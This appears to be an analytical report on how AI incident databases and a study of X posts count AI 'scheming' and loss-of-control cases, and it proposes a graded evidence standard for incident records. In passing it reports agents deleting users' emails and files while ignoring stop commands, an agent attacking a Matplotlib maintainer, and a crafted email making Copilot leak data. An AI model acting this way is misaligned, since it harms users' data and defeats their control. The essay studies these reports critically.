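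They also tested the scoring by having two human experts and nine language models score the same 52 posts. They measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large differences lower the result more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77.

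This doesn't quite show that Claude is a better judge than a person. The consensus was usually an average of the two experts' scores, which varies less than either expert's own scores and so is easier to match. Picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also makes the winner look slightly better than it is.

More importantly, the test measured whether raters agreed about posts, not whether the events happened. If two experts and a model all gave a convincing fake post a 6, the test would count that as perfect agreement, even though the incident was made up.

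### A tiny error rate and 183,420 posts

Even an excellent filter could let through many false reports, because nearly all of the 183,420 posts don't show a real incident. If Claude wrongly accepted only one in a thousand of those, about 183 of the 895 accepted posts, or a fifth, would be false reports. Unrelated mistakes rarely look like duplicates of each other, so most would remain after duplicates are merged and make up about a quarter of the 698 incidents. At an error rate of 0.5%, false reports could account for all 895 accepted posts.

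The 52-post test can't distinguish these cases. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb for failed reproductions, a model that made no mistakes on 52 irrelevant posts could still have an error rate of nearly 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 irrelevant posts without a mistake.

Investigating a random 100 of the 895 accepted posts would take less work. A researcher could ask each poster for the full conversation, the agent's log or the name of a colleague who saw the damage. This would estimate the share of false reports to within about 10 percentage points, and could catch fakes that rescoring would miss. Some posters wouldn't reply, so the estimate would have to be a range.

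The choice of threshold matters even more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the minimum score to 6 would leave 182, and reporting that number would have been just as faithful to the posts.

### 112 posts about one inbox

A single event would have distorted the results if duplicates had not been removed. An OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails from the inbox of a user called Summer Yue and ignored repeated commands to stop. Of the 895 accepted posts, 112 were about this event, and merging them accounts for more than half of the drop from 895 to 698. The event dates from late February, so counting each of these posts separately would have raised the final month's total from 319 to 430.

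Software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts also overlapped somewhat. This rule wrongly merged the cases of six different users whose data Claude had deleted, and a review of the larger groups separated them.

The review seems to have made the opposite mistake with Replit, a coding service. It counted five posts as five incidents, although the study's appendix describes two of them as later reports of losses already on the list and a third as a round-up of several companies' agents. One of the losses looks like a database deletion that made news in July 2025, three months before the study period. Yet the review counted 11 posts about Claude deleting a home directory as one incident, even though they were spread over 90 days.

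The appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for this "manual review", so the model that scored the posts may also have helped check the groups. The known mistakes change the total by only a few incidents. But nobody reviewed the groups of two, and a post on X can be dated months after the event.

### Could errors explain the growth?

The study's most quoted result is a 4.9-fold rise, from 65 incidents in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period the number of screened posts rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Constant error doesn't explain the difference:

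| Assumed false reports | Real incidents, first month | Real incidents, last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| 30% of accepted incidents | 46 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 0.1% of screened posts | 34 | 266 | 7.8-fold |
| 0.21% of screened posts | 0 | 208 | From nothing |

If the same share of accepted incidents is false every month, the errors don't change the growth rate. If the same share of screened posts is accepted by mistake every month, false reports grow only 1.7-fold, so they make growth look slower than it was. The last row shows the extreme case, in which every incident in the first month was false. Even then, 208 incidents in the last month were real.

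An error rate that changed could explain the rise. To keep real incidents at 34 a month, the rate would have to go from 0.1% of screened posts to about 0.53%. That is a big change in five months, but there are reasons to expect some movement:

- More people began using agents, whose ordinary bugs can delete files and leave a log that makes a convincing screenshot.
- Viral cases such as Yue's may have taught users to post evidence, and may have attracted hoaxers.
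- Chatbots often apologize at length when a user accuses them of something. Many of the study's examples include such an "admission", which can make a plain malfunction look deliberate.

The researchers report a probability of about 5 in a trillion that chance alone would produce such a large difference between the two months. This rules out random scatter, but the test doesn't rule out a change in who posts or what they post. When the researchers controlled for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, the fitted growth fell from about 47% a month to about 27%.

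Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise could come from more capable models, wider use of agents, different reporting habits or a greater tendency to misbehave, and that their method can't separate these. False reports alone are unlikely to explain the rise. A very plausible explanation is much wider use of agents, which would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as before.

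### What has happened since April

The Centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. In late August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. Half an hour later the same outlet published *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), with the same figures from the same source.

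The doubling is less dramatic when compared with the original study's figures. An anonymous repost, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, reports 306 incidents in July, an increase of 93.67%, which implies 158 in June. July therefore averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 in the last month of the study. If growth had continued at 47% a month, July would have had about 1,900 incidents.

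The repost also gives a running total of 1,664 by August. Subtracting the study's 698 and the figures for June and July leaves about 500 from mid-March to the end of May, or roughly 6 a day. So the daily count seems to have fallen in spring and then returned to its March level, unless the Observatory changed its method in between. July could still be the highest calendar month.

According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the Observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems.

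Bordoloi (2026), in *Research finds AI 'scheming' is increasing*, rejects this vocabulary, arguing that AI doesn't scheme or lie, though many of its creators do. The study partly concedes the point, acknowledging that the most damaging cases, such as deleted databases, might be better explained by misunderstood instructions than by a hidden goal. Someone whose database is deleted suffers the same loss either way, so the objection barely changes the number of incidents, but it considerably weakens the claim that 698 of them are evidence about scheming.

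### One death, many entries

AIM recorded the July figures as a single incident. The entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), is a composite record, which covers many separate events. A researcher who counts entries would count more than 300 cases as one incident.

AIM's four-day limit on adding articles can do the reverse, turning a death, the lawsuit over it and a feature about the lawsuit into three entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw entries increased nearly tenfold, but the remaining cases are too few to show much about the trend.

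The AIID has fewer duplicates, but composite records caused a different problem there. Mengesha and colleagues wrote a script in which a language model reads each record, decides whether it fits the question and estimates how many cases of harm it covers. The script then adds up the estimates:

| Type of harm | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 and 2025 | 2 records, 2 cases | 12 records, 10,014 to 110,025 cases |
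| Wrongful arrests after false face matches, 2022 and 2024 | 6 records, 6 cases | 6 records, 15 to 71 cases |
| Deepfake investment scams, 2024 and 2025 | 13 records, 13 to 1,101 cases | 21 records, 23 to 970,166 cases |

Of the 12 self-harm records for 2025, six describe individual people and three describe safety tests. The remaining three are composites. One covers a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI. The other two, which produce almost the entire total, cover OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The totals end in 14 and 25, which suggests that the model added very large round guesses to a couple of dozen ordinary cases at most.

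The OpenAI record shows why this is risky. A user who shows signs of suicidal thinking in a conversation hasn't necessarily received a harmful answer, so the number of such users isn't a count of harms.

Some double counting is deliberate. Atherton and McGregor allow the AIID to keep one record for a whole campaign, such as a series of deepfake scams, and another for a single scam within it that has its own date, victim or consequences. The same article can support both. Keeping both records helps people find incidents, and editors are supposed to link them, but anyone counting cases has to remove the overlap. Merging two names for the same company can also suddenly change that company's total, so Atherton and McGregor ask researchers to give the date of the data they used.

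### Separating harm from exposure

Even a perfect count can't show whether a technology is getting more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately. Exposure is the opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate.

Their clearest example is self-driving cars in the US. Companies reported 537 crashes involving injury or property damage to the federal regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the cars' mileage rose from about 57 million to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, partly from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. The rate still fell unless that mileage is more than 70% too high.

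The self-harm example is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. Bad responses increased by two thirds, whereas the AIID totals would have suggested at least a 5,000-fold increase. The share of conversations with bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%.

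These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's figures for the share of its users who have such conversations and on its own assessment of how well its models respond. Mengesha and colleagues apply those figures to every chatbot in the country. If companion apps popular with teenagers respond worse than ChatGPT, the improvement could be smaller or absent for the people most at risk. The researchers give a 59% probability that exposure rose while the rate of harm fell, 10% that both rose, and 32% that the evidence supports no classification. Those probabilities depend on rough guesses about how far off each estimate might be.

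Other denominators are easier to get, but the resulting rates measure different things. The OECD says on AIM's page that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. That may only be because other AI news, such as coverage of AI companies' share prices, has increased.

Shares of incidents can mislead in a similar way. In an analysis published by MIT, a language model sorted AIID records by cause and type of harm, and the proportion of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud and manipulation rose. Suppose a database has 50 technical failures among 100 incidents one year, and 50 among 250 a few years later because it added many more scams. The share of failures drops from 50% to 20%, but the number of failures hasn't changed. An editor's decision to search for scams could have the same effect.

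### When to give no number

Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurements, such as mandatory crash reports. When those aren't available, they combine partial sources, and if that fails, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 (such as 50 to 10,000 victims), the researchers give no estimate.

The researchers applied this caution to wrongful arrests. The AIID estimates rose from 6 to at least 15, even though matching records stayed at 6. A list from the American Civil Liberties Union had two cases in each of the same years. The researchers called the trend unclassifiable because state and local police don't systematically report how often they use face recognition, which left no good way to tell whether these arrests had increased or by how much.

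Under a simpler rule, the script should report no trend if either period has fewer than three fully matching records. The self-harm search found only two for 2024, so the script should not have reported a trend. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless describe the AIID totals as "directionally consistent" with their main estimate. Two records and two huge composites don't support their conclusion, but it doesn't depend on the AIID totals.

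Abstaining misleads people if they read "unclassifiable" as "no problem". An honest statement would be that the database contains six relevant records, at least some of which cover several people, and that nobody knows the total.

### Real harms that strict checks leave out

Demanding better evidence to exclude false records can remove more real incidents than false ones. Suppose that 75% of the study's 516 lowest-scoring incidents are real, as are 95% of the other 182. Raising the threshold to 6 would remove 129 false incidents and 387 real ones. The remaining list would be much more reliable, but it would contain fewer than a third of the original real incidents.

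Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass to enter a database: someone must notice it, recognize AI's part in it, make a record that survives and tell someone else, and the people running the database must then pick up the report and judge that it fits. If half of the remaining cases passed each stage, fewer than 2% would enter the database. For scams, they cite research finding that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organization. That research draws on surveys from 2005 to 2017, so the rate for deepfake scams may differ.

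The transcript study has the same difficulty. Its scoring instructions assign a 0 when there is no transcript, which is sensible for a study of transcripts. But a delivery driver whose account an algorithm closed has no conversation to screenshot, and an employee who watched an agent delete a client's files may not be allowed to post the log. AI companies can see far more than the public can. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by their models. Those episodes don't necessarily meet any database's definition of an incident, so their number can't be used to scale up the public count.

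Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their 698 incidents in the AIID and conclude that conventional databases systematically under-represent scheming. The gap is partly due to a difference in scope, because in many of the incidents an agent disobeyed an instruction but caused too little damage to meet the AIID's harm test.

Strict verification also omits some kinds of real incidents more than others. Suppose faulty software wrongly stops welfare payments to 100 people in each of two countries. In one, courts publish their rulings and local reporters read them, so 30 cases have a document or an article. In the other, only three do. A database that requires such evidence would show ten times as much harm in the first country. Atherton and McGregor warn of this kind of bias and expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language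 reporting.

Accepting every claim wouldn't fix the comparison, because people without a lawyer or press coverage may also lack the time, language skills or X account to make a claim, and hoaxers don't face these obstacles. To find the 97 missing cases in the second country, someone would have to look for them, for example by asking a legal aid office for anonymized case files or surveying people whose payments stopped.

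## A graded standard of evidence for incident records

A grade could show how strong the evidence for an incident is, which the word "reportedly" doesn't do. Intelligence services, medical reviewers and courts all grade evidence, and an incident database could borrow from each.

### The Admiralty system

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division began grading each report twice, and NATO still uses a version of its system. An officer gives the source a letter for reliability and the information a number for credibility:

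| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible (in older versions, confirmed by other sources) |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth unknown |

F and 6 mean there is too little information to judge the source or the claim, so they are not the worst grades. A whistleblower whom nobody has dealt with before gets an F, while a known liar gets an E.

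The two grades can differ a lot. When The New York Times described the supposed Golden Gate Bridge answer, an intelligence officer might have graded the story B6, with the B for a usually reliable newspaper and the 6 because no one knew whether the screenshot it passed on was true.

People don't apply these grades very consistently. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, as if they had one scale instead of two. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources tend to supply true information, but the instructions call for two separate judgments.

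In 1975, Michael Samet asked US Army captains to judge which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given reports with different grades, and to put a probability on each grade. In about a third of cases, the probabilities either contradicted the captain's choice of camp or were equal. In 2023, David Mandel and colleagues reported that people were less consistent when a grade's letter and number conflicted, but this result didn't hold under a different measure of the errors.

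Using more graders makes grades more reliable. Researchers who trained people to rate finished intelligence reports found that one person's ratings were unreliable but that averages across several raters were good, and they recommended at least three raters per report. The AIID has two incident editors.

The AIID would also learn little from the letter grade, because most people who report an AI incident do so only once and would get an F. It is more useful to know what the source could see and what they stand to gain.

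### GRADE and standards of proof

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate the combined evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. In the standard version, randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low.

Reviewers then lower the rating for weak methods, conflicting results, evidence from a different kind of patient, too little data, or signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. An incident editor reasons similarly when giving an embarrassing admission more weight than a flattering claim.

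GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome separately, which is its most useful feature for incident records. The evidence that a drug prevents strokes may be strong while the evidence about its side effects is weak. An editor could rate each claim in an incident record the same way.

Mengesha and colleagues cite GRADE as a precedent for using verbal labels when nobody can calculate a precise uncertainty. They base the overall confidence in an estimate on its most uncertain part.

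Courts require different amounts of proof for different decisions. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. That is how one jury could acquit O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995 and another could hold him liable for the same deaths in 1997. Incident database editors also make decisions with different consequences, such as whether to list an event, name a person or include a case in a statistic, so they don't need to require the same amount of evidence for all of them.

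Legal standards are no more precise than the Admiralty grades. In a survey that C.M.A. McCauliff published in 1982, US federal judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90% certainty on average, but their answers varied widely.

### A database that already grades its records

Airwars, a British nonprofit that investigates civilian harm in wars, already grades a public collection of allegations. It calls an incident "confirmed" if a specific belligerent has accepted responsibility, "fair" if two or more credible sources report it and a belligerent was probably active nearby, and "weak" if only one source reports it. In its work on Gaza, Airwars describes weak incidents as "place-holder" entries until more information appears. It also has a "discounted" grade and a "contested" grade, which is for competing claims of responsibility, such as when some sources blame an Israeli airstrike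 and others blame a misfired Hamas rocket.

These grades are simple enough for a small staff to use on events they can't investigate in person. But the "confirmed" grade depends on what the accused party is willing to admit, so a belligerent that denies everything can keep a well-documented killing at "fair" indefinitely.

### Four claims, four levels

The standard below is a proposal, and no incident database appears to use it in this form. The practice of grading each question separately comes from the Admiralty system and GRADE, the use of different thresholds for different decisions comes from the law, and most of the levels come from Airwars. Nobody has tested whether editors would apply the standard consistently.

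An editor would grade four claims: that the event occurred, that AI was involved, that harm followed, and that AI contributed to the harm. Each claim gets one of four levels. Here they are for the claim that a chatbot told a patient to stop taking insulin:

| Level | What the editor needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | An identifiable document that makes the claim | The patient posts a screenshot |
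| Authenticated | A check that an item directly showing the claim is genuine | The patient reopens the conversation on a video call |
| Independently confirmed | Two sources with separate knowledge of the claim | A nurse who was in the room also saw the answer appear |
| Admitted or officially found | An admission by a party with access and a reason to deny the claim, or a finding by a court or regulator that examined the evidence | The developer finds the answer in its logs and says so |

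A claim with no evidence gets no level.

Authentication has to apply to the item that shows the claim, such as a screenshot. A newspaper article about the screenshot is nearly always a genuine article, but that doesn't make the screenshot genuine.

The claim that AI contributed can't have a higher level than any of the other three claims, because it depends on all of them. If an editor is 90% sure of each of those three, the chance that all are true is between 70% and 90%, depending on how closely they are linked, and the chance that AI contributed can't be higher than that.

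An admission counts only if it goes against the interests of whoever makes it. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign would stay at "asserted", because publishing it also advertised what Claude could do.

The levels describe kinds of evidence, so the highest one isn't always the most convincing. A court can enter a default judgment because the defendant never turned up, without testing the claim. Editors should record which body made a finding and what standard of proof it used. They should also write any doubts about a claim next to its level, which is clearer than moving the claim down a level, as GRADE does. If two witnesses might share a mistake, for example, downgrading their evidence to "authenticated" would misdescribe it.

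### Preservation, status and the change log

Each record would also have a preservation field with four values: link only, stored text, full capture, and two captures by different custodians. This field has to be separate from the grades so that a well-preserved hoax doesn't look like good evidence.

A status field would show what has happened to the record since publication:

- Open: nobody has seriously challenged it.
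- Disputed: someone in a position to know contests one of the four claims and gives reasons.
- Source withdrawn: a level depended on a source that its publisher or author has since retracted.
- Rejected but kept: someone has shown that an essential claim is false, or the person it came from has taken it back. The number stays, with a short explanation.

The last status comes from the CVE list of software flaws. The second resembles the list's "disputed" tag, which can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. Under the program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, an organization that assigns CVE numbers as a last resort may publish a record with this tag even if a report doesn't prove that the flaw exists. Each party to a dispute must document its reasoning, which would be a good rule for incident databases too.

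The change log would record the date, the old and new values, the reason, and who made the change. For the attack on Matplotlib's maintainer, one entry might read: "February 15, 2026: Ars Technica retracted its article over false quotations. No level depended on the article, so the grades are unchanged."

The log should also name the version of the standard that the editor applied. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) prohibits applying rule changes retroactively to published records. Without a similar rule, an incident could appear to gain or lose support when only the definition of a level had changed.

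### A low bar for listing and a higher one for counting

An incident should be listed only if all four claims are at least asserted. If everything rests on a post by someone the editor can't identify, the event should also be authenticated. Leads that fall short would go into a private queue with the same fields, so that an editor can recognize a hoax when somebody submits it again.

The main statistics should include an incident only if the event, AI's involvement and the harm are all at least authenticated. AI's contribution to the harm may be only asserted, since outsiders can rarely establish it and requiring proof would exclude most incidents. A table of these statistics should therefore be titled "incidents in which AI allegedly contributed to harm".

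The thresholds differ because a wrongly omitted event may be lost for good, while one with weak evidence can stay on the list with its grades shown. Allmendinger and colleagues reasoned similarly about duplicates. They told their model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong merge "erases an incident".

Kumar and colleagues already do something like this in their catalog of AI agent failures. They mark 457 records as high-confidence and 30 as medium-confidence, usually because only a secondary report was available, and they exclude unsupported leads from all their statistics. They also separate real harm from demonstrations. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The title of a paper on the attack called it a "real-world exploit", but Kumar and colleagues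 coded it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

Their catalog also shows why a database should publish its results at more than one threshold. Of the records in which an agent acted, 33% involved real harm. Leaving out the catalog's 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable gave 32%. But the share could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how those records are classified. A reader who saw only the first two figures would think the result was firmer than it is.

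### Three cases

The table applies the standard to the Golden Gate Bridge answer, the Air Force drone and the Matplotlib agent. The drone has two starting points, depending on which version an editor read.

| Case | Event | AI involved | Harm | AI contributed | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge answer, as first reported | Asserted | Asserted | None | None | Open | Private queue |
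| Bridge answer, after the newspaper's correction | Asserted | Asserted | None | None | Source withdrawn | Private queue |
| Drone, from a headline that left out the simulation | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Open | Listed, not counted |
| Drone, from the conference summary | Asserted | Asserted | None | None | Open | Private queue |
| Drone, after Hamilton's correction | None | None | None | None | Rejected but kept | Not counted |
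| Matplotlib, on the day Shambaugh described it | Authenticated | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Open | Listed, not counted |
| Matplotlib, after the operator came forward | Independently confirmed | Authenticated | Asserted | Asserted | Open | Listed, not yet counted |

Almost all the evidence against the bridge answer comes from Google, so that answer isn't graded "rejected". The drone story is graded "rejected" because the officer who told it took it back.

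Under the standard, an editor could still have listed the drone story based on a bad headline, but the story would have been kept out of the statistics. Its row of four bare assertions would also have shown how little evidence supported it.

For Matplotlib, the event's grade started at "authenticated" because anyone could open the post and the GitHub thread. Other people who read the live post then confirmed it. The grade for AI's involvement rose because the public activity record showed 59 hours of regular work. The operator's statement would have raised it further if an editor or journalist had verified the operator's identity.

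The best-documented case in the table still doesn't count because the evidence of harm is Shambaugh's own impression of how many commenters sided with the agent. An editor could probably fix this in an hour by saving and checking a sample of those comments.

The four grades don't cover whether the operator ordered the attack, so that doubt has to go in the description.

The same rules would put the school strike in Minab on the list but not in the main count. Independent sources have confirmed the deaths, but the claim that AI played a role in choosing the school relies on anonymous officials.

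### What the AIID and the OECD already require

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a format that the OECD hopes governments and databases will share. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing systems, including the AIID and AIM, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

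The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional, so a form with only the required fields would not record when or where the event happened. A submitter must say how AI relates to the incident and can choose "direct cause", but there is no field for the evidence for that choice.

| Part of the proposal | AIID guide | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum evidence | One adequate source, with a ranking of preferred types | Supporting material of any kind |
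| Source's access and interest | Editors consider both, but there is no field for them | Submitters must give their role and relation to the incident |
| Separate claims | Editors check whether a source establishes AI involvement, harm and the date | Separate fields for AI's role and the type of harm |
| Strength of evidence | Cautious wording in the title and description | No field |
| Preservation | Full text of each report | Links or uploaded files |
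| Status | Editors revise, reclassify or remove a record, but there is no status field | No field |
| Change log | Optional notes, plus a note when the scope of an incident changes | No field |

The AIID is closer to the proposal than it looks in the table. Atherton and McGregor already have editors ask most of the necessary questions, and they provide a template note for attributing uncertain AI involvement to a source. But editors record the answers in the wording of a title or in an optional note, where software can't easily count them. The grades would mostly give those answers a fixed place in the record.

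The AIID could borrow the OECD's requirement that submitters state their relation to the incident. An authority that adopts the OECD format could add evidence grades without breaking it, since Perset and colleagues expect some users to make further criteria mandatory.

### Would it take too much time?

The AIID added 148 records in the three months to the end of July. Grading them at ten minutes each would have taken about 25 hours, or two hours a week. Grading the roughly 1,800 existing records at the same speed would take 300 hours. Ten minutes is a guess, and tracing a story through a dozen newspapers takes longer.

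Editors don't need to grade the backlog of old records right away. Atherton and McGregor say that an editor who changes an old record doesn't have to research its missing system tags, and the same could apply to grades. Ungraded records would be labeled "not graded". The CVE Program also lets its assigners of last resort limit their effort when resources are short.

Quality control is harder. A second person reviewed all 487 records in the agent catalog but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly reported no measure of agreement. Before adopting the standard, the AIID's two incident editors could grade the same 50 records without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagreed about what counts as "authenticated", the definitions would need revising.

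Greater efficiency wouldn't be enough to keep grades current. Two people can't watch thousands of sources for corrections, so many grades would describe the evidence as it stood when somebody last checked. Showing the date of that check is honest, but the grade may still be out of date.

Delay is a smaller problem, because if scammers are using a cloned voice to empty bank accounts this week, an editor can list the scam as asserted today and improve the grades later. European regulators plan a similar approach. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the European Commission's reporting template requires little information about causes at first and leaves the root cause to a final report. The AI Act's deadlines for a first notification run from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

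Publishing quickly puts innocent people at risk when a claim turns out to be false. The editor can leave out the name of a private person or small business until the event is verified. This protects them reasonably well unless other details in the record identify them.

### Victims who can't come forward

Like other strict checks, this standard would leave out some real victims. For example, the main count might never include a driver who lost their account because of an algorithm's decision and is afraid of being identified.

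Part of the answer is to let a source be anonymous to the public but known to the editor. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats whether reporters are anonymous as one of seven basic design choices. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, for example, asks pilots for contact details so staff can follow up, then removes whatever would identify the pilots. An incident editor could review the driver's messages privately and mark the event as authenticated, noting that the documents aren't public. Readers would then have to trust the editor, and the database's staff would have to protect the driver's identity.

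A database could also relax a requirement where it is unrealistic. In Gaza, Airwars found that sources rarely name Israeli forces, so it grades a credible incident as "fair" if even one source names a belligerent. It still labels such cases "single source claims" in a separate field. This is a sensible compromise, though "fair" then represents different evidence in Gaza than it does elsewhere.

Neither remedy helps someone who has no document and no witness. A database should at least publish the number of merely asserted cases next to the main count, so that readers can see how many reports the statistics leave out.

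### Developers who control the logs

For many chatbot incidents, only the developer can verify what the system wrote. The developer could therefore keep an embarrassing case at a low evidence level by saying nothing, much as a belligerent can in Airwars's records.

Editors can limit this power. A developer's bare denial shouldn't lower any evidence level, though it may justify the "disputed" status. Under a similar CVE Program rule, others should accept a supplier's decision that its product has a vulnerability, but the rule doesn't give the same weight to a supplier's denial. Editors can also note in the change log that they asked for the logs on a certain date and got no answer.

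Under a graded standard, a company that searches its logs and admits mistakes will have more incidents at the highest level of evidence than one that refuses to look. Ranking companies by confirmed incidents would therefore punish the honest ones. Publishing admissions separately from other findings would make this bias easier to spot, but some journalists would rank the companies anyway.

A graded standard of evidence doesn't give anyone access to the logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyze incidents or hold developers accountable when the reports stay inside the companies. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed developers to giving authorities the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, as far as they could reconstruct them. That would help regulators, but not necessarily the public.

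Even with full access, finding nothing in a developer's alerts doesn't show that nothing happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Hoaxers who read the criteria

Forgers can use a public standard to learn what evidence to fake. The delivery-app hoaxer sent a reporter a fake badge and a fake technical document, and a hoaxer who knew the standard might also have produced a second "employee".

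Keeping the criteria secret would be worse than publishing them, because honest victims wouldn't know what to save and researchers couldn't tell what a grade meant. The database can publish the levels and keep some of its checks private, such as the questions it asks someone who claims to be an employee. The higher levels are also hard to reach by forgery alone, because they require a person the editor can identify, a court file or a company's own records.

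"Authenticated" is the easiest level to exploit. A genuine share link, for example, doesn't reveal hidden instructions. This is one reason the main count also requires authenticated evidence of harm, such as a letter that a hospital confirms sending.

That requirement gives the least protection when the alleged harm is small and private, such as an afternoon's lost work or a deleted folder of photographs. There may be no institution to ask and no second witness, and an editor has no good way to tell a real incident from a hoax in which someone deleted their own photographs.
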